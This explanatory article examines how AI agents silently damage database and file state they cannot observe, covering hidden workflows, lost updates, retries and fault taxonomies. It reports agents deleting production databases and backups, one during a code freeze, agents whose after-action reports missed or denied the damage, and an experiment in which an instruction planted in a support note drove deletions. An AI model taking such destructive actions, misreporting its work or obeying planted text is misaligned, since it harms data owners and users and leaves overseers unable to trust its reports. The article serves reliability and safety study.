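# AI agents that silently damage system state they cannot observe

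## What does it mean for an agent to damage state it cannot see?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human approval of each step. A tool is a function that another program runs when the model calls it, for example to query a database, edit a file or send a message. Agents now write to live systems, changing stored records and settings that customers and other software depend on. An agent learns the effect of a write only from the tool response, often a line such as "1 row updated". A write can return a success message and still break something elsewhere. Silent damage is a change that breaks a rule the system should satisfy while the agent receives no sign of it.

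### The agent loop

*How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its AI agent Claude Code, describes the cycle an agent follows. The model receives a prompt, its tool definitions and the conversation so far. It replies with text, requests for tool calls, or both. The surrounding program runs the calls and returns the results to the model, which replies again. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. A developer can require approval for every call or let chosen tools run without it.

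The same documentation walks through a request to fix the failing tests for one file. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code, edits it, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. It bases that report on what the tools returned, which is enough if they returned everything relevant. If the edit had also broken a feature that no test covers, the model would have seen the same output and stopped at the same point.

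### What a production system stores

Someone who asks for a correction to a customer record usually has one row of one table in mind. But orders, payments, tax settings and other tables refer to that row, and other data is copied or computed from it. O'Reilly's *Derived Data*, part of a textbook on data systems, notes that applications commonly combine several datastores, indexes, caches and analytics systems, and need a way to move data between them. The textbook distinguishes systems of record, which hold the authoritative version, from derived data. A search index or a monthly sales report is derived data. It can be wrong because its source was wrong, and it can stay wrong after someone has repaired the source.

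A production system also stores configuration, which determines how programs behave, and control files, which other software acts on. Terraform, a tool for creating and removing cloud infrastructure, keeps a file that lists the resources it manages. Backups are also state, and an agent with enough access can damage them along with the original data. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry stored information between sessions, adds task ledgers, permissions, credentials, audit records and the conditions that trigger later actions to this list. Several of these can take effect long after anyone last looked at them. For example, a cached credential can keep granting access after the user meant it to expire.

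The hidden state, for a given agent, is whatever part of all this its tool responses do not reveal.

### Partial observability and a definition

The partially observable Markov decision process is decision theory's standard model of an actor that cannot see all of its surroundings. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents in company workspaces, and *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a company's IT-management database. When the agent takes an action *a*, the system moves from state *s* to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives an observation *o* that depends on *s′*. The agent never sees *s* or *s′* directly, so it must choose its next action from the history of its own actions and observations. In an example from the first paper, the action updates a customer record,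 and the observation is the updated record, a success message or an error. The state is the entire workspace, which may include millions of files, plus service configurations and logs.

Many different states produce the same observation. A tool can return "record updated" whether the update changed only that record or also triggered twenty further changes.

An invariant is a condition that should hold of the system's state at all times, for example that every payment matches one order. Silent damage occurs when *s* satisfies an invariant, *s′* breaks it, and *o* is an observation that a harmless transition could also have produced. Bayes' rule gives the amount that the agent can learn from *o*:

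odds of damage after *o* = odds of damage before *o* × P(*o* | damage) ÷ P(*o* | no damage)

If the tool returns "1 row updated" whether or not the edit caused damage, the message has probability 1 in both cases and does not change the odds of damage. Suppose that one in fifty edits of some kind breaks an invariant. After the success message, the chance of damage is still one in fifty. Prior knowledge of the system can change that estimate, because an agent that knows about a risky rule starts from different odds. A further read can also change it, if the read returns something different when there is damage.

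The definition has borderline cases. An agent that expected to change one row and receives "3 rows updated" has a warning, though a weak one if duplicate records are common. The formal model also assumes that *o* reflects *s′*, which is not always true. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes reads that return the old state just after a write and compound actions that only partly take effect, both familiar faults in distributed systems. An agent can therefore check its work against the wrong version of the state.

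### An invented example

Suppose a charity moves its office from Austria to Germany and asks a software supplier to correct the country on its account. The supplier's agent changes the country in the account's row, and the tool returns "1 row updated". The agent reads the row back, finds "Germany" and closes the ticket.

Years earlier, a developer had added a rule that automatically resets the tax category to the new country's default when a customer's country changes. That is right for most customers, but this one has an exemption certificate on file.

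| Stored item | Before (*s*) | After (*s′*) | What the agent received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, in the customer table | Austria | Germany | "1 row updated", then the row itself |
| Tax category, in the tax table | exempt | standard | nothing |
| Exemption certificate | valid | valid | nothing |

The broken invariant is that a customer with a valid certificate has the category "exempt". At the start of the next month, the billing program reads the tax table, as it should, and adds tax to every invoice the charity receives. The charity's bookkeeper complains about a billing error. Nothing on the invoice connects the error with a change of address some weeks before.

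Ordinary databases support rules of this kind, called hidden workflows, which change further records in response to a write without telling whoever made it. *Overview of Trigger Behavior*, from the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, describes triggers, which are functions that the database runs automatically on certain kinds of write. According to the manual, one sensible use is to carry an update over to other tables. A trigger's changes can fire more triggers, with no direct limit on the number of levels. A trigger runs in the same transaction as the write that set it off, so if the trigger raises an error, the database undoes both and the agent receives an error. Damage from a trigger can therefore be silent only when the trigger runs as written, without raising an error.

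The row count in the example is also literally true. In SQLite, a database engine that runs inside other programs, the usual count of changed rows includes only those the statement changed directly. It omits changes made by triggers and by foreign keys, the links through which a change in one table can pass to another. A second counter, which keeps a running total, includes the foreign-key changes. The tool's author chooses which counter to return, so part of what is hidden from an agent depends on tool design.

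The database accepted the new tax category because no check enforced the rule about certificates. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, study a similar gap in simulated airline customer service. Company policy forbids cancelling certain reservations, but the cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists, so a forbidden cancellation can go through without an error. They call such tools policy-permissive and the result a silent wrong state. A tool that enforced the policy would have returned an error and left the reservation unchanged.

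The airline agent had more information than the agent in the invoice example. Its instructions included the policy and it could read the reservation, so it could have foreseen the violation. The damage still counts as silent because the tool response to a forbidden cancellation looked like the response to a permitted one.

### Hidden from the agent, or hidden from everyone

An agent may lack information that someone else can see. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) follows an agent that investigated database faults without permission to query the production database. In one incident, several processes were each waiting for a lock that another held. The agent had the application's log, which cut off the details. It showed that a process was waiting for a particular row, but not which process held the lock. The complete report was in the database server's log. In another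 incident, the agent had to write a small probe and deploy it to production to see live locks, so it had to change the system to observe it better.

In the invoice example, an audit log that recorded the new tax category would put the supplier's staff in the position of that database administrator. The agent still would not know what it had changed, but the staff could find out by querying the log. If there is no such log, or nobody reads it, the wrong category is in practice hidden from everyone until the invoices go out.

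Silent damage can happen even in a heavily monitored system, because the checks may not cover the part that breaks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. At least 28 times, a failure's error signal never reached a human in usable form. People caught roughly 70% of the silent failures by looking at the system's output, while the tests and health checks kept passing through most incidents. The study covers one system and silent failures in general, so the 70% figure can't be assumed to hold for bad writes by agents.

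Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, distinguish between evidence of harm in the record of what the agent did and evidence in the world it changed. In their example, an agent sends a slide deck to a group the user named. The record looks like routine internal email, and the outside address appears only in the group's membership list. They gave one AI judge the record and another read access to the changed system. Of the 127 harms on which both judges returned a verdict, the judge with system access caught 33 that the other missed, and both missed 18. In one of those 18, the judge reading the final state could not tell a deleted document from one that had never existed. Detecting harm therefore sometimes requires a record of the earlier state, even with full access to the present one.

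The two cases need different fixes. Giving the agent wider read access or alerting a person may reveal the damage if someone already holds the information. If nobody monitors the state, someone has to work out which invariant to check before access is useful.

### Neighbouring failures

Researchers have named several failures that partly overlap with silent damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as the writes an agent makes minus the writes the user authorised. The invoice example contains none, because the user asked for exactly the write that the agent made. An agent that forwards one of two emails with the same subject line, without asking which the user meant, does cause collateral damage, but its own record shows the act. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) call it harmful success when an agent completes a task correctly but also causes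 unintended harm. In their example, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without merging the same text twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file. The user may not notice, but the agent wrote the line that emptied it. Silent damage is narrower because the harmful effect must be missing from what the agent received.

Accidents that visibly destroy data are the kind that make the news. People soon notice a missing database, but they may not notice a wrong tax category. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases of visible destruction. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted an application's production database during a declared code freeze. In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club ran Terraform's destroy command against an out-of-date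 control file and deleted the production database together with its automated snapshots. In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume that held both the production database and its backups.

However, even large losses can be invisible to the agent that causes them. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments with Valkey, a database that keeps its data in memory, 57 trials ended in data loss. In 23 of them, the agent issued a command meant to empty the test area and emptied the production data instead. The command returns the same acknowledgement whichever database it empties, so the agent could not tell from the response that anything was wrong, though any user of the application would have seen the loss at once. In the DataTalks.Club case, too, the loss was obvious, but it began with a control file that no longer matched the system.

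An agent is deliberately deceptive only if it has information about the damage and misreports it. After silent damage, the agent's report is false but agrees with everything the tools returned. The two are hard to tell apart from the report alone. The Replit agent told the application's owner that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback then restored the data. The agent could have been lying or mistaken. Kaya and colleagues tested small open-weight models and found that at least 4% of the reports agents wrote after causing damage missed or denied the change. In 17% of the damaging trials, the agent ran out of turns before reporting anything, which is neither deception nor a failure by the system to reveal the damage. To distinguish these cases, an investigator needs the tool responses the agent received as well as its closing summary.

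An outside attack differs in that the attacker chooses the write. Kaya and colleagues planted an instruction in a customer-support note and asked agents to summarise recent notes. On four of the database engines, where the agents had only the minimum permissions the vendors recommend, deletions requested by the planted text accounted for between a third and a little over half of the original rows lost. Those permissions allow row deletions, so the database accepted them. Each one looks like an ordinary deletion by an authorised account, with no error, and only the text of the note shows that someone else requested it.

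## How does an ordinary action corrupt something out of sight?

Even without an attacker, an ordinary write can cause silent damage if it triggers a hidden workflow, breaks a rule that the tool does not check, or changes a file that other software treats as instructions. It can also cause damage if an earlier step failed, if it relies on out-of-date information, or if it runs twice.

### Hidden workflows

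In the tax example, one hidden rule changed one other record. Hidden rules can also trigger each other, as Gupta and colleagues show in a test installation of ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage equipment, support requests and user accounts. The installation has more than 4,000 business rules, which act immediately inside the database, and 55 active workflows, which can run through many steps and reach other systems.

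Two of the workflows deal with equipment and security clearance. The first runs whenever an asset's assignment changes, and lowers the recipient's clearance by one level if they now have more than three assets. The second runs whenever someone's clearance changes, and takes away any asset that requires a higher clearance than they now have.

In the paper's example, an agent has to assign assets D and E to User X. Both require exactly X's clearance, so both assignments look permissible. The table below traces the two workflows with invented numbers. X starts with clearance 3 and holds A and B, which require level 1, and C, which requires level 3. D and E also require level 3.

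| Event | What the agent received | X's clearance | Assets X holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 | A, B, C |
| The agent assigns D | success | 3 | A, B, C, D |
| The clearance workflow runs | nothing | 2 | A, B, C, D |
| The asset-removal workflow runs | nothing | 2 | A, B |
| The agent assigns E | success | 2 | A, B, E |

The agent has received two success messages and would report that X holds all five assets, but X holds only three. X has lost C, although the request did not involve removing it, and holds E without the required clearance. The asset-removal workflow does not correct this because it runs only when a clearance changes, and assigning E does not change any clearance.

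The agent could have noticed the drop by checking X's clearance again before assigning E. But some workflows run after the tool has returned, so an immediate check may still show the old level. An agent that knew both rules could have foreseen the problem before assigning D.

The tool could also return a list of everything that changed, although such lists can be long. One sample audit log in the paper has 88 entries in four tables for a single update. Of these, 78 are newly created, and the table names suggest that many concern routine matters such as metrics and service deadlines. An agent therefore can't treat every unexpected change as damage.

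Another remedy is to build each constraint into the platform, so that the platform rejects forbidden assignments. Gupta and colleagues object that this can be expensive, and that some constraints are temporary or do not apply to every use. Domain experts designed the paper's action sequences to trigger cascades, so the example illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how common it is.

### Tools that permit what the policy forbids

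A hidden workflow changes something beyond the agent's request, whereas a policy-permissive tool causes damage by making the requested change even when policy forbids it. In the airline simulation that Reddy and colleagues used, the cancellation tool doesn't check the fare, the timing, the insurance or whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip, although the policy allows or forbids a cancellation based on these conditions.

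The same paper contrasts this with a simulated shop, whose cancellation tool enforces its own rules. The tool checks that the order is still pending and that the reason for cancelling is valid. If either check fails, it returns an error and changes nothing. The agent can then explain the refusal to the customer or try something else.

Suppose an airline customer says a ticket is insured. The agent believes the customer and cancels the reservation, even though the reservation shows no insurance. Rereading the reservation does not reveal the mistake, because it is now marked as cancelled, as the agent intended. To avoid the mistake, the agent would have to check the reservation against the airline's policy before cancelling.

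A tool can enforce some rules but not others. The airline's tool, for example, rejects a reservation number that does not exist. A tool that runs any database command enforces only the constraints that the database's designers declared, which seldom cover all of a company's policy. Permissive tools can be reasonable for experienced staff, who sometimes have to make exceptions.

The obvious way to prevent this is to add the missing check to the tool, or to a gate, which is a fixed program in front of the tool. This works for rules that can be checked against the stored data. Reddy and colleagues wrote such checks for an airline's rules on cancellations and baggage allowances, and for its rule that an agent may never change the number of passengers on a booking. Another check blocks the agent from writing to any record it has not read during the session. A rule about why a customer wants to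 cancel is harder to enforce, because the database may contain only the customer's own claim.

### Files with a second meaning

*When Errors Become Narratives* describes a personal-assistant system that uses OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that message their user through apps such as WhatsApp. After dealing with an alert, the agent wrote notes recording that the task was complete and saved them in its workspace as HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as a scratch file, but the runtime, the software that runs the agent, reserves that name for a control file.

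When the control file contains any text, the runtime instructs the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. The gateway, which passes messages on to the user, deletes that acknowledgement from whatever it sends. For the next 13 hours, the model answered every message from the user with the acknowledgement, so the user received nothing.

Each component worked as designed, and none raised an error. If the agent had read the file back, it would have found its notes exactly as it had written them, because the damage came from how another program interpreted the file.

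To remedy this, the operator intercepted all the agent's attempts to write to HEARTBEAT.md and substituted a placeholder containing only comments. The operator also adopted a general rule that the agent's ordinary file tools must not be able to write to any path with a special meaning for the runtime, which requires someone to list those paths first. If the agent receives an ordinary success message after the substitution, it will wrongly treat its notes as saved, so an error would be more informative.

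Many other systems handle a file according to its name or location. On many Linux computers, an executable script in /etc/cron.daily runs once a day. In some software projects, a file in the "migrations" folder changes the database the next time someone deploys the program. An agent that saves a draft in either folder also schedules it to run.

### A failed step that later steps depend on

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on a Windows computer. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells his post-mortem. He asked the agent to rename its working folder and move the contents into another folder. The agent replied that it could not rename a folder it was inside, and proposed to create a new folder and move the files there. It ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder,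 and then the commands to move the files. Gupta could not find the new folder, and the agent could not recover the files.

According to his post-mortem, mkdir had failed and the agent did not notice. He explained that when the target folder does not exist, the Windows move command renames the file to the target's name. Each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. He criticised the agent for never checking that the folder existed. The AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* repeats this explanation as an allegation.

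The overwriting part of the explanation is doubtful. Anuraag Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool worked and had produced the analysis with AI's help. Programmers quoted that admission in a Hacker News discussion of his post, which the website frontpage reproduces. One pointed out that overwriting should have left a single file under the target name, but the output showed no such file. Another wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto one filename. A third claimed that the command creates the missing folder, which contradicts both the post-mortem and the other critics.

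According to Microsoft, the Windows move command asks for confirmation before it overwrites a file, unless it runs from a batch script, which an agent might use. PowerShell, a different Windows command line, has its own command for moving files. Microsoft says that if the destination folder is missing, this command gives the first file the folder's name and then produces an error because a file with that name already exists. The documentation does not settle what happened, because the published accounts do not establish which of the two command lines the agent used.

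In the message quoted on Hacker News, the agent gave another explanation. It said that mkdir had probably "failed silently", that the files had gone "to an unknown location", and that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside its project folder. If that is correct, the agent could send files to a place it could not search.

In all of these accounts, the agent moved its user's files before confirming that the destination existed. Whether the damage counts as silent depends on what mkdir returned. If it returned an error, the agent overlooked a warning; otherwise, the agent had no sign of trouble until the user looked for the folder.

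Listing the parent folder's contents between the two steps would have shown whether the new folder was there. The agent could also have copied the files, checked the copies and only then deleted the originals. That order protects the files even if nobody finds out what went wrong with the move.

### Stale reads and lost updates

The result of a check can be out of date by the time the write happens. In a lost update, two writers start from the same version of a record, and the later write erases the earlier writer's change without either writer receiving an error.

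Suppose an agent has to correct a customer's phone number, and its tool can only replace the whole record. While the agent is working, the customer uses the company's website to withdraw consent to marketing emails.

| Time | Agent | Website | Stored record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the record | – | old number, consent: yes |
| 2 | prepares the correction | changes consent to "no" | old number, consent: no |
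| 3 | writes the whole record | – | new number, consent: yes |
| 4 | receives "1 row updated" | – | new number, consent: yes |

The customer has opted out and has probably seen a confirmation, but will continue to receive the emails. If the agent reads the record back, it finds the new phone number and the same consent value it saw at the start, so the update appears to have changed only the phone number.

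Any program that reads a value and later writes it back can overwrite a change made in between, a familiar database problem called a lost update. Agents can be more exposed to it because the gap between their read and write is often long. An ordinary program may take a few milliseconds, while an agent may consult several documents and wait for a person's approval before it writes.

A database transaction protects only the operations inside it from interference by other operations. If each tool call runs in its own transaction, the agent's read transaction ends before its write begins, and even the strictest isolation setting will not prevent other changes in between. Some settings are too weak even when the read and the write share a transaction. PostgreSQL's default, Read Committed, would still allow the loss in the table.

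In the phone example, a tool that changed only the phone number would have been enough. That does not work when the new value depends on the old one, as with a stock count. In that case, the tool can instruct the database to subtract one from the current count.

A more general remedy is to give each record a version number. The agent reads version 7 and makes its write conditional on that version:

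`UPDATE customers SET phone = '555-0100', version = 8 WHERE id = 42 AND version = 7`

If someone else has changed the record since the agent read it, and every writer increases the version number, no row matches the condition and the database returns "0 rows updated". The agent can then read the record again and start over. The row count is now informative in terms of the earlier Bayesian formula, because the database can no longer return "1 row updated" after a conflicting change to that record.

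Version numbers on individual records do not protect rules that span several records. Suppose every account must have at least one administrator, and an account has two, Ana and Ben. One agent checks that there are two and removes Ana. At the same moment, another agent makes the same check and removes Ben. They change different records, so both version checks pass, and the account is left with no administrator. To prevent this, each agent's tool has to run the check and the removal in one transaction at the strictest isolation level, called serializable, or use a version number for the whole account.

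An agent can also read stale data when it is the only one writing. Large systems often answer reads from replicas, which are copies that lag slightly behind the main database. An agent that updates the main database and then reads from a replica may find the old value and conclude that its write failed. Setting the same phone number again does no harm, but repeating a payment sends the recipient the money twice.

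### Retries that repeat a write

Duplicate payments can happen even when the agent reads only up-to-date data. Suppose an agent requests a refund of €40 and receives no reply within the time limit. The request may never have reached the payment system, it may still be running, or the refund may have gone through and the reply been lost. The agent can't tell which happened. If the refund succeeded and the agent tries again, the customer receives €80, but the agent sees the same timeout and success message it would have seen if only the retry had worked.

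A timeout at least gives the agent a warning, but often the agent never sees it, because the tool, or the software library that sends the tool's requests, retries automatically and returns only the final success. Retries at different levels also multiply. If the library, the tool and the agent each make up to three attempts, one intended refund can produce 27 requests.

Some operations are safe to repeat in the sense that doing them twice leaves the same state as doing them once. They are called idempotent, and the condition for an operation *f* on a state *s* is:

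*f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*)

Setting a customer's country to Germany is idempotent because doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, unlike adding €40 to a balance. But retrying an idempotent operation is safe only if nothing else changes the same data between the two attempts. Suppose an agent sets the country to Germany and the reply gets lost. A colleague then corrects the country to Switzerland, and the agent's retry changes it back to Germany, so the colleague's update is lost.

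An idempotency key makes a non-idempotent operation safe to repeat. Payment services such as Stripe accept one along with a request. The procedure is as follows:

1. The client creates a unique key for the intended refund and saves it before sending anything.
2. It sends the same key with every attempt at that refund.
3. If the key is new to the server, the server makes the refund and stores the key together with its response.
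4. If the server already has the key, it returns the stored response and makes no second refund.

The server has to record the refund and the key that identifies the request in a single transaction, because a crash between the two would leave a refund without a key, and the next attempt would repeat it. It also has to reject duplicate keys, in case two attempts arrive together. If an outside bank carries out the refund, the server's transaction cannot cover the bank's records, so the server has to either pass a key on to the bank or check with the bank whether the refund went through before trying again.

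Agents also make it harder to decide where the key should come from. If the tool generates a new key on every call, it is protected against its own automatic retries, but an agent that notices a timeout and calls the tool again gets a new key and makes a second refund. The tool could compute the key from the customer and the amount, but it would then block a legitimate second refund of the same amount. It is better to compute the key from something that identifies the task, such as the support ticket number combined with the disputed item. The key must also survive a restart of the agent, which may otherwise resume the task with no record that it already sent the request.

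If the payment system does not accept keys, the agent can look up recent refunds before it retries. This is less reliable, since the first request may still be running and the list may come from a replica.

### Missing rules, stale state and unconfirmed effects

These mechanisms differ in what was missing when the agent acted, so reading back the record or file it had just written would help in some cases but not others.

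| Mechanism | What was missing | Would reading it back reveal the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden workflow | knowledge of the rule | only if the workflow also changed that record |
| Policy-permissive tool | knowledge of the rule, or a check that applied it | no |
| File with a second meaning | knowledge of the rule | no |
| Lost update | fresh state | no |
| Failed step | confirmation of the effect | yes, if the agent looks before the next step |
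| Repeated write | confirmation of the effect | only if the agent looks for duplicates |

The policy-permissive tool fits this scheme least well, because the airline agent had the rule in its instructions but did not apply it to a particular reservation. An agent can also lack more than one piece of information in a single incident. In the clearance cascade, the agent did not know about the workflows, and its information about X's clearance was out of date by the time it assigned E.

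An agent can read more to get fresh state and confirm an effect. This helps much less when the agent does not know the rule, because it then has no reason to look at one table rather than another.

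## Which kind of fault is this in the taxonomies of distributed systems?

Database engineers dealt with lost updates and duplicate payments long before agents existed, and reliability researchers have several schemes for classifying such faults. Some schemes classify problems by the stage they have reached, others by how a server misbehaves or by who can see the problem. The invoice example can be classified under each scheme.

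### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a common vocabulary for the field. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is dormant until something activates it, and an error is latent until something detects it.

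The invoice example follows this chain:

1. **Dormant fault.** A developer wrote the tax rule without an exception for customers with certificates. It did no harm until such a customer changed country.
2. **Activation.** The agent changed the charity's country, which set off the rule.
3. **Latent error.** The tax table held "standard", and no message reported it.
4. **Failure.** The billing program added tax to an invoice.

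The chain can continue into other systems, because one system's failure is an external fault for any system that relies on it. If the charity's bookkeeper enters the invoice without noticing the tax, the charity's accounts will be wrong too. But an error doesn't always lead to a failure. If a clerk had happened to reset the category before the end of the month, the charity would have received a correct invoice.

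According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability. In their terms, the agent's write is the external fault, even though the user asked for exactly that change, and the incomplete tax rule is the vulnerability. The rule ran as its developer specified, so the specification was faulty. Avižienis and colleagues allow for faulty specifications, and add that people may recognise such faults only by their consequences.

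The paper's term "silent failure" can be confusing because it means that a system delivers no service at all, as when a server stops sending messages. In the paper's vocabulary, silent damage is a latent error, and the wrong invoice is an unsignaled failure.

### Cristian's classes

*Understanding Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Cristian, 1991) classifies failures by how a server departs from what it should do. The *Instructor's Guide for Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg Distributed Systems* (Addison-Wesley, 1994) explains that this scheme assumes a service is correct only if both its response to the client and its effect on the server's resources are correct.

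| Class | What the server does | Does the invoice example fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | stops responding until someone restarts it | no, the database kept running |
| Omission | leaves a request unanswered | no, the agent received a reply |
| Timing | answers too early or too late | no, the reply came on time |
| Response: wrong value | returns a wrong result | no, "1 row updated" was true |
| Response: wrong state transition | has a wrong effect on stored data | yes, the tax category changed |

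A wrong state transition combined with a correct response is almost exactly the definition of silent damage. The transition here is wrong only if the server is taken to be the supplier's whole account system, which is supposed to respect exemption certificates. The database engine by itself did what its programmers told it to do.

Textbooks also differ on what the class means. Lecture notes from UNSW in Australia define a state transition failure as a departure from the correct flow of control. The tax rule would not qualify under this definition because it took its normal path through the code. The reading in the instructor's guide, based on the effect on resources, is the useful one here.

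A problem can change class as it spreads. When the billing program issues the invoice, it returns a wrong value to the customer. Retries can also change a problem's class. According to the instructor's guide, they hide omission failures but may produce response failures instead if the operation is not idempotent. In the refund example, a lost reply (an omission) became a second refund (a wrong state transition).

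### Byzantine faults

The broadest class is the Byzantine fault. In the lecture slides *Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Krishnamurthy includes servers that compute incorrectly, ignore the protocol or have been modified by an attacker. A wrong state transition falls within this class, but so does almost every other fault. Avižienis and colleagues use "Byzantine" more narrowly, for failures that look different to different users. The wrong tax category does not meet that definition, because every program that reads the tax table gets the same wrong answer.

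The standard defence is to run several copies of the server. To tolerate *f* faulty copies, the system needs 3*f* + 1 in total, so it needs four copies to tolerate one faulty copy. With *n* copies, a client can wait for only *n* − *f* replies, because *f* copies may never answer. Up to *f* of those replies may be wrong, and the remaining *n* − 2*f* must outnumber them, which requires *n* > 3*f*.

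Four copies of the supplier's database would not have helped the charity, because each would have received the same valid request, run the same tax rule and stored the same wrong value, "standard". Replication protects against faulty servers, but these servers would all have been working correctly.

### Gray failure

Faults can also be classified by who or what can observe them. *Gray Failure*, a 2024 talk by Li and Huang about Microsoft's Azure cloud, attributes most major breakdowns in cloud systems to subtle faults rather than complete stops. Huang and colleagues introduced the term gray failure in 2017 for a component that "appears to be working but is broken", as quoted in the course slides *Reliability in Modern Cloud Systems* (2025). The key feature of gray failure is differential observability, in which a fault affects applications while the monitor meant to detect it reports that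 the component is healthy. For example, a server may answer every test message from the monitor but drop one in ten customer requests.

| | The user is unaffected | The user suffers |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor reports health** | normal operation, or a latent error | gray failure |
| **The monitor reports a fault** | false alarm, or a fault the system has contained | detected failure |

For the first few weeks, the invoice example is a latent error that has not affected anyone. It becomes a gray failure when the billing program charges the tax. Differential observability therefore does not cover the period before the first wrong invoice, when someone could fix the problem by correcting one row. After that, the supplier also has to cancel invoices and return money.

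Gray failures usually produce general symptoms, such as timeouts and exceptions, that someone can find by looking in the right place. A wrong tax category produces neither, and an observer has to know the rule about certificates to recognise it.

### Broken guarantees in ordinary software

Software can break its own rules in this way without any agent. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) studies cases in which a system broke a guarantee but kept running and gave no explicit error. For example, ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate their work, guarantees that it will delete certain temporary records when the client that created them disconnects. In one case, a client crashed but its record stayed, and other programs kept trying to connect to the crashed client.

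The researchers searched the issue trackers of nine widely used systems, including the databases Cassandra and MongoDB and the file system HDFS, and found 38,786 resolved server bugs above minor priority. They drew random samples totalling 1,922 tickets, of which 747 described likely production failures. In 268 of those, the system had silently broken a guarantee. They analysed 109 of these in depth, preferring those with enough information and discussion.

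On average, silent violations made up 39% of the sampled failures in each system, ranging from 20% to 57%. The samples include only failures that someone noticed and reported, so they miss undiscovered violations, and the true share may be higher.

Most of the broken guarantees were in writing. In 53% of the 109 cases, the system broke a guarantee in its programming interface. In 24% it broke a documented guarantee about internal behaviour, and in 10% it ignored a configuration setting. In the other 13%, it broke a guarantee that users expected but nobody had written down. The documentation did not prevent the violations because it was written for people to read, and no program could check it.

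In 40% of the cases, the system met its guarantee at first and violated it later. HDFS, for instance, initially placed copies of a file on different racks of machines, as its policy required, so a check immediately after the write would have passed. After some machines failed, all the copies were on one rack.

More surprisingly, 68% of the failures broke guarantees that had existed since the system's first major stable release. One might expect the oldest guarantees to be the safest, since they have had the most testing. Lou and colleagues give three reasons why they are not:

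- Developers rewrite old code, for example to run several tasks at once, and introduce new bugs.
- New features interact badly with old ones. When HDFS gained encrypted folders, the change to its older snapshot function contained a bug.
- Some bugs lie dormant until a rare condition occurs. One ZooKeeper bug appeared only when a server's clock changed unexpectedly, and went undiscovered for six years.

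In 73% of the cases, at least one existing test covered the broken guarantee, but often only under one timing or configuration. The researchers' tool, Oathkeeper, derives more general checks from such tests.

A company's rules about its data are in a similar position, since many are old and people know them from documents or habit. An agent is a new kind of client that may combine old operations in ways nobody has tried, so it could plausibly expose dormant faults of the kind Lou and colleagues found. The parallel is incomplete because the software in their cases usually contained a bug, while a lost update or a forbidden cancellation can happen when every program works as its developers specified.

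### Failures between correct systems

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) examines cross-system interaction failures, in which each system behaves correctly by its own specification but the systems interpret what passes between them differently. In one such incident at Google, a monitor that was no longer registered reported a resource usage of zero for the company's user-identification service. The quota system read the zero as the expected load and cut the service's resources, causing an outage that affected YouTube and Gmail.

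Tang and colleagues collected 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and attributed 11 of the incidents to this cause. Those 11 outages lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours. The reports gave few technical details, so the researchers also sampled 360 issues from seven open-source systems that companies often run together. They read each issue and found 120 more cases.

The HEARTBEAT.md incident fits this description well, because the programs interpreted the file differently. But 74% of the 120 open-source cases appeared as crashes, which somebody is likely to notice. The class therefore explains what caused the incident, but not why it stayed silent for 13 hours.

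### What is different about an agent

All of these schemes predate language-model agents or leave them out. Unlike most software components, an agent behaves differently across identical runs, takes instructions in ordinary language, tends to fail in the same way as its copies, and reports on its own work.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured the variation between runs by giving 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the same tasks five times each. They scored each task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had switched off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. Many models were also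 sensitive to how the instructions were worded.

Avižienis and colleagues call faults that engineers cannot reliably reproduce "elusive faults". They are common in large software systems, where they depend on rare combinations of internal state and requests. Variation between runs is therefore an old problem, but it is more serious with agents. A successful test is good evidence that an ordinary program will succeed again on the same input, but much weaker evidence that an agent will.

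Variation also complicates voting between copies, which relies on correct copies giving the same answer. Two agents may correct a record in different but equally acceptable ways. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) notes that the classical guarantees against Byzantine faults apply to deterministic algorithms, and that it is unclear how they carry over to language models. In its experiments, groups of agents had to agree on a single number, and no agent had a stake in which number they chose. Groups that failed usually never reached agreement, and seldom agreed on a corrupted value.

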